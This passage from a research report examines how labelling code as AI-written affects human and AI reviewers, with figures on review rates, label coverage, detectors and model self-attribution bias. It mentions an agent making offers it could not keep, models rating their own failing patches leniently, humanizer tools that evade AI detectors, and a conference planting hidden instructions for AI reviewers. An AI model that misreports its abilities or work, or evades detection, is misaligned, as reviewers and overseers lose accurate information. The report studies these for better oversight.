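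| Only people commented, as a share of reviewed pull requests | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 28.4% | 25.9% | 1.6% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as other people's. The counts imply that about 74% of agents' pull requests in the other repositories went unreviewed. So the headline figure mostly reflects which repositories the agents worked in. Many of the other repositories may belong to small teams that rarely leave review comments on any pull request.

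People did take part differently when an agent had written the change. About a quarter of the human comments on those changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check. Duma and colleagues call this steering and distinguish it from direct human review. These categories describe how people phrase their comments and are a poor guide to how many faults they find. A reviewer who notices that the payment code can charge a customer twice might write "@copilot fix the retry logic", which counts as steering, while a comment that says only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review. The records also leave out anyone who reads every line and approves without commenting.

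For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 discussions attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Most of these don't show how people review AI-written code, because an AI reviewer started more than half of them and nearly all the rest were about code written by people. Only 6,519 (2.3%) began with a person commenting on an agent's code.

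Those conversations were 11.8% longer than conversations in which people reviewed other people's code, at about 2.0 comments instead of 1.8. The extra discussion could come from closer scrutiny or from the agent being hard to work with. One 16-turn conversation included an exchange that wouldn't have revealed a fault in the code. A reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the agent agreed, then admitted that it couldn't create one. The reviewer ended up complaining about its empty offers.

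Zhong and colleagues found that a related code change followed 47.6% of human reviews of people's code but only 17.5% of human reviews of agents' code, a gap that is mostly a product of how they counted. They divided conversations into stages according to whether a person or an AI was commenting, so a reply from a human author kept the conversation in its first stage, while a reply from an agent moved it to the next. The 47.6% therefore covers nearly all of the conversations about people's code, while the 17.5% counts only changes that followed without a reply from the agent. About 66% of the conversations about agents' code continued past the first stage. Of the 34% that ended there, roughly half led to a change, which is close to the figure for people's code. The conversations that ended early may have been the simpler ones, so this doesn't prove that reviews of agents' code are equally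 productive.

The survey and the records both suggest that reviewers are less likely to ask for explanations of AI-written code. In the records, questions aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of human reviewers' comments when a person had written it and 17% when an agent had. In the survey, 70.9% of respondents would ask for clarification of complicated logic in human-authored changes, compared with 50.0% for AI-authored ones. Reviewers may see little use in asking an agent why it did something. They could miss some faults as a result, since a question such as "what happens if this request arrives twice?" can make a human author notice the problem.

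The evidence is less consistent on strictness. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes an analysis of GitHub records in which people merged agents' pull requests (accepted them into the project) several times faster than those written by people. This is odd if reviewers are twice as likely to block AI-written code when in doubt. Part of the explanation may be who does the reviewing. In the same records, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. A developer who has just watched an agent make a change will probably approve it sooner than a stranger would. The survey respondents may have been thinking of strangers' work.

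Agents' pull requests receive more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author checking their own work. Both definitions are defensible, so *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* treats such trends as unstable.

In mid-2025, people merged more than half of the accepted agent pull requests in that analysis without any human review. By early 2026, the figure had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. However, another study that the analysis cites found that individual reviewers commented less and approved more as they gained experience with agents. Both findings could be right if projects began to require reviews while individual reviewers checked the code less carefully.

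### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

None of these records isolates the effect of a source label. Zhong and colleagues, for example, identify an agent's code by the account that submitted it, and reviewers can see the same account name, so every change in the AI group was visibly AI-made. To measure the label's effect, researchers would need some changes that agents made but reviewers believed were written by humans. The human group probably also includes code that people generated with an assistant and submitted under their own names. If reviewers treat such code like an agent's, the comparison will understate the difference that AI authorship makes.

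The changes themselves also differ. A maintainer might give an agent routine work, such as updating documentation, and leave the redesign of the payment system to a colleague. Reviewers would then have fewer faults to find in the agent's work and less reason to discuss it, whatever they thought of AI. A longer change also has more places for a fault and more lines to comment on. The studies reviewed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* disagree about whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's, and about whether projects accept them more readily. Duma and colleagues did not control for size or complexity.

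Differences in quality between agent and human changes are the most serious problem in measuring detection. Suppose reviewers' comments identify 30 faults in 100 agent changes and 20 in 100 human changes. If the agent changes contained 60 faults and the human changes 25, the reviewers caught half of the faults in the agent changes and 80% of those in the human changes. They would have commented on more faults in the AI-written code but missed a larger share of them. Researchers can calculate these rates in an experiment where they plant the faults, but not from a repository, which records only the faults that somebody noticed.

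Comparing projects before and after they adopt a policy seems more promising, because much about a project stays the same. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026) did this in *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished*. According to the summary in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, projects that adopted an explicit AI policy had more disclosure of AI use, richer interaction during review, and differences in code quality. The rules probably did increase disclosure, since many of them call for it. This increase complicates other measurements, because a project can appear to receive more AI-written code after adopting a policy when contributors have only started disclosing it.

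The other differences are harder to attribute to the policy. Projects often write one because they are already in trouble, as the reasons that Robles and German collected suggest. Suppose a project usually gets 10 careless pull requests a month, gets 40 in March, adopts a policy in April and gets 12 in May. The policy may have worked, or March may just have been a bad month. But if careless AI contributions are increasing everywhere, results may get worse even after a project adopts a policy that helps. Comparing these projects with similar ones that have no policy would reduce some of these problems, but projects that adopt a policy probably differ from those that don't, for example in how overworked their maintainers are.

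Policies also combine many rules. In Hora and colleagues' sample, the most common combination covers whether AI code is allowed, how involved a person must be, what to disclose and who is accountable. Many also threaten to close poor pull requests without much review or to ban the people who send them. If reviewers discuss changes more after such a policy, the disclosure label may have prompted them, or they may have had more time because they spent less on the worst submissions.

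A policy could improve the code without improving review. Some careless contributors will go elsewhere when they learn that they must disclose their use of AI and explain every line. The project would then accept fewer faulty changes because it received fewer, even if reviewers caught the same share as before. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to count the faults that reviewers missed, some of which appear only after months of use. They have had little time to do this. Of the 92 dedicated AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and projects had already revised about half of the 92 at least once.

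## Missing and false labels

Most open-source projects don't ask contributors to disclose AI use, and those that ask rely on contributors to comply. A reviewer may therefore see a source label on some AI-made changes and none on others. Label coverage is the share of AI-made items that carry a source label. When coverage is low, labels may help reviewers check the labeled changes but make them less careful with the unlabeled ones, some of which an AI also wrote.

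### What reviewers can infer from a missing label

Suppose AI writes half of a project's code changes and people write the other half, and 20% of the AI-written changes are faulty, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. Without labels, a reviewer who knows these figures should expect 15% of changes to be faulty. If every AI-written change is labelled, the reviewer should expect only 10% of the unlabelled changes to be faulty, because people wrote all of them. The reviewer can then reasonably be a little less strict with unlabelled changes, even though labelling hasn't changed the code in them.

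With 60% coverage, the 700 unlabelled changes include 200 that AI wrote, and 12.9% of the 700 are faulty. A reviewer who assumes that people wrote all the unlabelled changes will still expect only 10% to be faulty, and will let too many faults through.

Fact-check warnings can lead to a similar mistake. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people were more likely to believe the false headlines without one. They seemed to assume that someone had checked those headlines and found nothing wrong. MIT News reports that the two experiments had 6,739 participants in the United States, and that the effect disappeared when true stories carried a "Verified" tag. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists when researchers explain the labelling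 policy to participants.

A fact-checker's warning is a judgment about accuracy, so readers have some reason to think a headline without one has passed a check. A missing source label is weaker evidence of accuracy, since it suggests only that a person did the work, and people make mistakes too. We might therefore expect source labels to affect readers' judgments of unlabelled items less than warnings do.

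### Experiments with members of the public

The experiments on this question used members of the public, not professional reviewers. The participants judged posts and headlines quickly, and nobody depended on their answers being right, so the results are only a rough guide to how a trained reviewer would respond.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half of the posts had an AI-generated image and half had a human-made one. Half of the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. A third group saw the label on two-thirds of the AI images and, wrongly, on one-third of the human-made ones.

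People in the two groups with labels rejected more of the false claims that came with AI images, but they rejected more of the true ones too. They also believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images. The changes were small. For example, people rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

People seem to have shifted their criterion in opposite directions, becoming stricter about labelled posts and more lenient about false claims in unlabelled ones. They did not get better at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′ fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a barely significant difference.

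The experiment was a harsh test for two reasons. First, the label didn't help participants tell whether a claim was true, because half of the claims with AI images were true. A label on code could be informative, since AI-written code may have more faults than a colleague's. Second, participants had little other evidence to judge by, as a d′ below 0.5 indicates. Signal detection theory predicts that the label will influence a reviewer less if they can judge the work itself.

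The participants were bad at telling whether labels were missing. Of those who saw only correct labels, 67.3% said afterwards that some AI images had lacked one, compared with 72% of those who had seen unlabelled AI images. The wording of the question may have prompted some to say yes, but it seems unlikely that reviewers could estimate label coverage just from the work they see.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about whether labelling some items changes how people judge the unlabelled ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. But Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people. In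 the second, ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.11, so any effect was probably small. The results may differ because a missing label is direct evidence about an image's authenticity but only indirect evidence about a headline's accuracy.

In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, human-written headlines falsely labelled as AI-written also lost between 0.12 and 0.20 points, about as much as correctly labelled AI-written headlines. True and false headlines lost similar amounts, so the label made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had written the whole article without supervision. When the researchers explained that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style, the label had no significant effect. The experiments are now partly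 dated, since the first took place in 2023, when few people had much experience of AI-written news.

In a 2024 experiment in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight science posts by GPT-4, four accurate and four misleading. The researchers put a red notice on some at random, saying that software had detected AI-generated content. The notice made accurate posts about 0.2 points less credible on a five-point scale and misleading ones about 0.7 points more credible. This nearly erased the gap between them, which was about 0.8 points without the notice. The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, and so trust factual-sounding claims from them. The result may depend on the particular posts, since there were only eight. But *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* reports that labels had no significant effect on the credibility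 of either accurate or inaccurate posts.

People can also believe a label without changing their judgement. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans each read one AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. Of those told that an AI wrote it, 94.6% believed the label. The messages moved people's support for the policy by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the labels did not significantly change this effect. Compared with no label, the confidence interval for the AI label's effect ran from −1.7 to +2.0 points.

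Participants in that experiment saw only one message, so they couldn't compare labelled and unlabelled items. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had, so they didn't treat a missing label as proof of human authorship. Labels may matter because of the contrast between items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people trusted Airbnb hosts' profiles less when told that AI had written them, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Most reviewers now work with such a mixture.

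### How much coverage is enough

The 1,000 code changes from earlier show how labels could help with some items and still reduce the total number of faults caught. The changes contain 150 faults, 100 in AI-made changes and 50 in human ones. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of faults without labels, while with labels they catch 80% of the faults in labelled changes and 60% of those in unlabelled ones. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for professional reviewers.

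| Label coverage | Faults caught in labelled AI changes | Faults caught in unlabelled AI changes | Faults caught in human changes | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels in use | None to catch | 70 of 100 | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| 60% | 48 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 30 of 50 | 68% |
| 75% | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 70% |
| 100% | 80 of 100 | None to catch | 30 of 50 | 73% |

Full coverage helps a little, 60% coverage does slight harm, and the break-even point is 75%. In general,

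break-even coverage = L / (A × (G + L)),

where G is the gain in the hit rate on labelled items, L is the loss on unlabelled items, and A is the share of all faults that are in AI-made items. Here G and L are both 10 percentage points and A is two-thirds.

Break-even coverage depends heavily on L. If reviewers lost only 5 points on unlabelled changes, it would fall to 50%. If they lost nothing, which is roughly what Altay and Gilardi found for headlines, any coverage would help. Break-even coverage also depends on how much more often AI-made changes are faulty than human ones. If both were faulty equally often, A would be one-half, and even full coverage would only break even.

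A change of criterion could easily produce hit rates like these. The reviewer in the theory section has a d′ of 1.5 and considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm. If this reviewer always expected the right fault rate, they would catch about 75% of faults when no changes were labelled. With full label coverage, they would catch 82% of faults in labelled changes and 64% in unlabelled ones.

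At 60% coverage, if this reviewer assumes that people wrote every unlabelled change, they catch 71% of faults instead of 75%, but wrongly flag 17% of sound changes instead of 20%. By their own weighting of missed faults and false alarms, they do about as well as with no labels. If they knew that coverage was only 60%, and so expected 12.9% of unlabelled changes to be faulty, they would do slightly better than with no labels. So the harm from partial coverage comes from reviewers overestimating the coverage.

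### Why people leave labels off

Contributors have an obvious reason not to disclose AI use, because they bear most of the disadvantages of a label while the reviewer and the project get most of the benefit. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected AI use. Engineers in the experiment by Acar and colleagues rated an author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI, though Microsoft's engineers showed almost no such penalty. Reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues were more than twice as likely to say they would block a change they had doubts about if an AI had written it.

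*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) uses signalling theory to explain why self-declared labels can be unreliable. Some signals are reliable because they are hard to fake. Leaving off an AI label takes no effort, so these labels are reliable only if other people enforce them.

Concealing AI use can backfire if people suspect it anyway. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photo or a matching AI image. People who thought the image was AI-generated rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photo was real. Labelling the AI image slightly reduced this penalty. But participants formed these beliefs themselves, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to think its photo was AI-generated.

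Some people leave labels off without meaning to deceive. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran with 18 people, participants pointed out that users may forget to add a label. One had tried Instagram's AI setting and couldn't work out what it did. Labels stored in an image's metadata also disappear when someone takes a screenshot. Code contributors also have to decide whether an AI's suggestion for three lines out of forty counts as AI use.

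It is hard to measure how often people comply, because a count of labels doesn't show how many items should have had one. Violations of stricter rules give a hint. ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, let its peer reviewers use AI only to polish reviews they had written themselves. Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews. If that is anywhere near right, many reviewers broke the rule. However, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, argue that the estimate probably includes many reviews that a person and an AI wrote together. The estimate is also weak evidence about people who may use AI freely and only have to disclose it.

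The people who omit labels may be those whose work most needs checking. Suppose that coverage is 60%, that careful contributors label their AI-made changes while careless ones don't, and that 15% of the labelled AI changes and 27.5% of the unlabelled ones are therefore faulty. The average for AI-made changes is still 20%. But under the assumed hit rates, reviewers would catch 66% of all faults, down from 68%, because more of the faults are in unlabelled changes, which they read less strictly.

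### Using software to detect AI work

An organisation could try to fill gaps in labelling with software that detects AI-written text. The developers who failed to recognise AI code show that people can't do this reliably themselves. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on peer reviews. They took reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without AI, and had AI models polish the grammar and flow of some of them. The models also wrote new reviews of the same papers. The table gives the share of each kind that the detectors classified as AI-generated, using the harder of the study's two sets of AI reviews.

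| Detector | Written by AI from a basic prompt | Written by a person, polished by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

All five detectors misclassified some polished reviews, including LogLikelihood, which misclassified 0.4% of those in the easier set. The two detectors with the fewest false positives also missed most of the AI-written reviews, so they are nearly useless for labelling.

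The commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, look much more promising. If they did as well in real use, coverage would be about 96%, far above the 75% needed in the example. False labels on 3% of polished reviews would also be tolerable if their only effect were more careful reading. A false label might not even make the checking worse, since in Daems and Macken's translation experiment, professionals improved texts more when the stated source was false.

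Flagging an AI-polished review is a mistake if the label means "an AI wrote this", but not if it means "the author used AI". Under the second meaning, a detector would need to flag every polished review. Pangram would miss most of them, because it classified 74.7% as human. GPTZero classified only 10.5% as human and put most of the rest in a "mixed" category.

Detectors also do worse when people try to hide their use of AI. Saha and colleagues ran some reviews through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. Pangram classified all of the AI-written reviews in this test as AI before the rewriting, but afterward it classified only 44.6% as AI and 48.2% as mixed. The three free detectors caught none of the rewritten ones. GPTZero still caught 86.7%, but it also classified 65.6% of the polished reviews as AI-written, up from 3.0% before the rewriting. So disguising a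 permitted use of AI would have made a reviewer far more likely to be accused.

Detectors can also be less accurate on text from new AI models. Saha and colleagues trained a detector that worked very well on text from the models included in its training. When they left one model out, the detector wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews that this model had polished. All of these tests used English prose, typically a few hundred words long. A forty-line code change gives a detector less evidence, and a project's style rules make everybody's code look more alike.

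### The cost of a false accusation

A detector's error rate can be low enough for labeling text but too high for punishing people. NeurIPS 2025, another machine-learning conference, had more than 75,000 peer reviews. Saha and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 0.1% could lead to 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct, and a rate of 3% to 2,250. The larger figure assumes that everyone had polished their review with AI, since Pangram flagged none of the reviews that people wrote unaided.

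When fewer people break the rule, a larger share of accusations are false, so an organiser should trust each one less. Suppose people wrote 4,000 reviews and had an AI polish them, as the rules allowed. A detector that flags 3.1% of these will produce 124 false accusations. If AI wrote another 2,000 reviews, the detector will correctly flag about 1,970, and 6% of accusations will be false. If AI wrote only 200, it will correctly flag about 197, and 39% of accusations will be false.

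Organisers can reduce the risk of false accusations by requiring more evidence. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) after Pangram had checked each paper in many short sections and flagged a large share of them. If Pangram's errors were independent, it would be extremely unlikely to flag most sections of an honest author's paper. The errors may not be independent, though, because an author whose natural style resembles an AI's could be flagged in many sections. The organisers of the ICML 2026 conference used a method that doesn't depend on style. They hid instructions in the papers for any AI reading them to leave a secret mark in its review, which makes false accusations very unlikely.

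False labels do harm even when there is no formal punishment. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. Participants in the focus groups worried that artists' original work might be labeled as AI, and one group wanted a way to appeal. A false label could get a programmer's change blocked and give them a reputation for hiding AI use. Saha and colleagues point out that once people know detectors make such mistakes, those who did conceal their AI use can also blame the software. This makes real concealment harder to prove.

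## Designing a labelling policy for review

An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch more errors has to decide more than whether to label AI work. It can show reviewers an earlier checker's conclusions or withhold them. It can also label a whole change or only a few lines, add other information to the label, and require the reviewer to do something. The evidence on these choices is uneven, and it is strongest on whether to show earlier conclusions rather than on whether to disclose the source of the work.

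### Recording the source and showing it

A review tool can record that an AI made a change without showing that record to the reviewer. If AI-written code charges a customer twice, the record helps the team find other code from the same assistant. It also lets the team work out whether AI-made changes are faulty more often than human ones. A reviewer who doesn't know how the error rates compare may respond to a label by becoming too strict or too lenient.

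Showing the source is harder to justify. Tang's participants repaired more bugs when they knew an AI had written the code, and French mammogram readers corrected more errors when they knew whether a person or an AI had read the scan first, but neither experiment closely resembled ordinary code review. Singh and colleagues detected no effect on developers' decisions, and Greek teachers let more harsh marks stand when an AI had given them.

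The extra reviewing time is a minor objection to labels. Khojah and colleagues measured an extra 15 seconds on a 25-line passage, so 1,000 such passages would add only about four hours. The effect on unlabelled work is a bigger worry, because labels can lower the total number of faults caught if coverage falls below the break-even level. The evidence for showing the source is therefore weak, though it slightly favours doing so where coverage is high and reviewers can run the code.

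### Holding back the earlier verdict

There is a stronger case for hiding a verdict until reviewers have recorded their own. Blinded reading raised the hit rate in the Netherlands and didn't measurably lower it in England, and skin pathologists moved towards diagnoses they had seen. Jarmak describes an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tried to make 199 people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. The participants accepted fewer wrong answers, but still accepted some. They gave the most effective methods the worst ratings, so a satisfaction survey is a bad way to choose between methods.

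Reviewers may not lose much by waiting to see an AI's review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on AI code review, cites a controlled study in which expert developers saw reviews written by an AI. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and led them to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

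Revealing the verdict after the reviewer has recorded a judgement mostly answers the main objection to hiding it, which is that reviewers can't use a good verdict as evidence if they never see it. The reviewer can then change their answer, but the tool should keep both, because some of the pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Hiding the verdict also produces more disagreements, which somebody has to settle.

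### How much of the work one label covers

Suppose an AI wrote 30 lines of retry logic in a change to payment code, and the programmer added 10 lines of logging. A label on the whole change warns the reviewer about all 40 lines. If the label covers only the AI's 30 lines, the reviewer knows where to look but may skim the other 10.

Labels on small units of code are also easily lost. Programmers edit generated lines, copy them elsewhere and combine several commits into one, and any of these can separate a label from its code. Jarmak recommends labelling the smallest unit that keeps its label through the project's ordinary handling of code, and suggests testing this by putting labelled code through each of those operations. In one of Jarmak's own projects, the surviving tags showed only that AI authorship was at least 14.5%.

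There is little evidence on how much code each label should cover. People searching for faint letters did better when boxes marked every place to look, but none of the code experiments compared labels covering different amounts of code. Labelling each block of AI-written code seems reasonable, though this is a guess. If a project's tools can't preserve those labels, a single reliable label on the whole change would be better.

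### What to attach to a label

Telling reviewers only that AI was involved may do very little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who saw an AI system with no label, a plain AI label, or a warning that it tended to flatter its users. The plain label changed none of the measured opinions of the system. The warnings changed some, but had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice. Telling reviewers about a weakness may therefore not be enough unless they can also check for it.

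Reviewers can check the code against the prompt that produced it, as some of Khojah's participants did, but the prompt can leave out things its author overlooked. If the programmer never mentioned repeated requests, the code will match the prompt even if it mishandles them. It is probably better to attach the original task as well, such as the customer's complaint about endless retries.

A label that lists the tests that ran and includes a way to run more has better support. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people's reliance on wrong AI answers depended on how much effort checking took and how much they stood to lose from a mistake. For retry code, Jarmak suggests a test that moves a fake clock forward through a failure and recovery, so that a reviewer could see in seconds whether the customer pays twice. But "all tests passed" is itself a verdict, and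 an AI may have written tests that share the code's mistaken assumptions. The label should describe what the tests cover so that the reviewer can notice gaps.

A list of known error types should help reviewers search for errors, provided it is current and comes from the organisation's own records. A short list is easier to keep current. The list can also draw attention away from other faults, so a team worried about this can have reviewers open it after a first reading.

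Naming a responsible person matters to reviewers. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. A responsible person can answer questions such as "what happens if this request arrives twice?" But names also reveal rank, and the Microsoft engineers rated the same code lower when they were told a junior author had written it. A tool could confirm that somebody will answer questions but withhold the name until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This evidence covers what reviewers want and think, and none of these studies measured whether naming an owner helped reviewers find more faults.

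### What a label should set off

A policy could require a second reviewer for labelled changes, or require the reviewer to answer a question before approving them. For a change to payment code, the reviewer might have to name the test that shows a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice. The reviewer would have to look for the test to answer, but could tick a box marked "I have reviewed this" without reading anything.

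A required check takes time, so a team that adds one and keeps the same deadline may get hurried answers where careful ones matter most. Jarmak mentions a pathology study in which time pressure made automation bias errors more severe, though not more frequent.

If labelling a change as AI-written triggers extra checks, contributors also have another reason to leave the label off. Checks triggered by the risk of the change, such as an extra test for anything that handles payments, are harder to avoid because the tool can detect which files changed. Jarmak also reports that Kale and colleagues raised the detection rate by about 15% when they sent selected cases to people instead of spreading oversight over every case. They were trying to catch AI agents that misbehaved covertly, and they compared detection rates with false alarms held at 1%, so the gain may differ in ordinary code review.

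Whatever the action is, it has to be able to stop the change. One of Jarmak's systems required a reproducible failure before anyone could alter the code, but it let changes through when a program that the check depended on was missing.

### AI reviewers and stated authorship

Many review processes now include an AI checker, which may also be influenced by being told who made the work. Researchers have tested this by giving a model the same material labelled either as its own work or as someone else's.

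*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and counted how often the model still reached the right final answer. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, presented it again as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory, and counted how often the model explicitly rejected it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write code patches and then rate their correctness, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

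| Experiment | Measure | Work appears as the model's own | Work appears as somebody else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui, 14 models | Correct final answers | 64.5% lower on average | Baseline |
| Chen and colleagues, 12 combinations of model and task | Wrong claims explicitly rejected | Baseline | 23 to 93 percentage points higher, significant in 10 of the 12 |
| Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5's patches | Chance of rating a working patch above a failing one | 89% to 92% | 99% |

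The last row is the most relevant to code review because it includes both working and failing patches. If the two bell curves have the same width, the drop corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 3.3 to between 1.7 and 2.0. The main change was that GPT-5 rated its failing patches more leniently.

The other two experiments warrant more caution. Tsui inserted the errors, and the 14 models lacked the step-by-step reasoning that most current models use. When models saw their own natural errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Chen and colleagues found no improvement in final answers, because the models had often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Chen and colleagues also added a second copy of the claim when changing its apparent source, so repetition may explain some of the increase.

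In these experiments, the model's own work usually appeared earlier in the conversation, which is different from labelling it as the model's. When Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a new conversation and merely stated that the same model or another model had written them, average risk ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10. An organisation should therefore run its AI checker in a new conversation and present the code as submitted work. Deleting the author's name from the prompt seems less important.

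The effect of a reviewer's position in a review chain can also look like bias. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), AI agents traced a fault correctly 13.4% of the time when it began in their own company's part of a chain and 44.3% of the time when it began in another company's. The gap disappeared once the researchers compared agents at the same distance from the fault.

Labels describing a human author have had mixed effects. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 435 pieces of vulnerable code and 435 sound counterparts. LLaMA 3.3 flagged 46 percentage points more of the vulnerable code and 45 points more of the sound code when told that the author was a newcomer with a poor record instead of an experienced contributor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely responded to the author description on average, but an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" instead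 of "safe" made it flag 28 points more of the vulnerable code and 32 points more of the sound code. GPT-5.2 shifted somewhat in the opposite direction.

So these labels changed the models' criterion without improving discrimination. The shifts may have been so large because the task was too hard, since a reviewer with a low d′ should respond more to a label. Only about half of the code that the models flagged under the author labels was vulnerable, which is close to what guessing would produce, because half of all the code was vulnerable.

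Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in scientific papers and varied the authors' institutions. Two AI reviewers found about the same share of the errors whether the institutions were prestigious, obscure or hidden. An instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Detection was so low that a harmful label could not have reduced it much, but the instruction clearly had a larger effect than any label in the experiment.

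Some experiments measured only scores, and a change in score doesn't show whether a model would find more errors. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score selections of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher under the label "your own selection" than under "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) changed only the name of a document given to three recent models. Names that suggested an AI author lowered the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10 for two models and raised it by 0.1 for the third. Neither study counted the faults AI reviewers found in identical code when told it came from an AI or from a person.

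### One change from draft to arbitration

These choices can be combined in a single review chain. The table follows the payment change through it.

| Step | What this party sees | What it doesn't see yet | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI drafts the change and a programmer submits it | The task and the existing code | Nothing withheld | The tool records the source, prompt and tests automatically |
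| Another AI conversation checks it | The task, the code and a way to run tests | Who wrote the code and how they explained it | A few cents |
| A colleague reviews it | The task, the code, labels on AI-written blocks, and what the tests cover | The AI checker's verdict | About a minute to record a judgement |
| The same colleague looks again | The AI checker's findings | Nothing withheld | A few minutes if the two disagree |
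| An arbiter settles remaining disagreements | The code and both sets of findings | Which findings came from the AI | Perhaps 20 minutes per case |

The arbiter sees the findings because a claim such as "a repeated request charges the customer twice" can be tested. Hiding who made the claim should prevent the arbiter from siding with a senior colleague or the AI out of habit. This arrangement is extrapolated from medical arbitration, and no experiment has tested it on code.

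*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives realistic figures for the AI check. Three current Claude models reviewed 90 patches, each at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The largest model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 47% of the wrong patches at medium effort, and no model accepted fewer than 45% at any level. Across all models and levels, 9% of correct patches were rejected. A review cost about 9 cents with Opus and about half a cent with the smallest model.

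Suppose 1,000 AI-written changes include 200 faulty ones, and an AI checker catches 53% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 9% of the sound ones. A colleague who reviews the changes without seeing the checker's verdict catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%. Suppose also that a colleague who sees the verdict first accepts half of the "no problems found" verdicts without reading further. The table counts the colleague's first answers and assumes that the checker's and colleague's mistakes are otherwise independent.

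| Per 1,000 changes | Verdict shown first | Verdict held back |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that both approve | 61 | 28 |
| Faulty changes that both flag | 74 | 74 |
| Faulty changes on which they disagree | 65 | 98 |
| Sound changes on which they disagree | 101 | 138 |

Holding back the verdict sends the arbiter 33 more faults and 37 more sound changes. At 20 minutes each, these 70 extra cases take about 23 hours. Recording a judgement for every change takes another 17 hours, so each additional fault takes a little over an hour of work. That is little time to spend on a fault that charges customers twice, but a lot for a misaligned button. The AI check needn't delay anyone, because it can run while the change waits for a reviewer.

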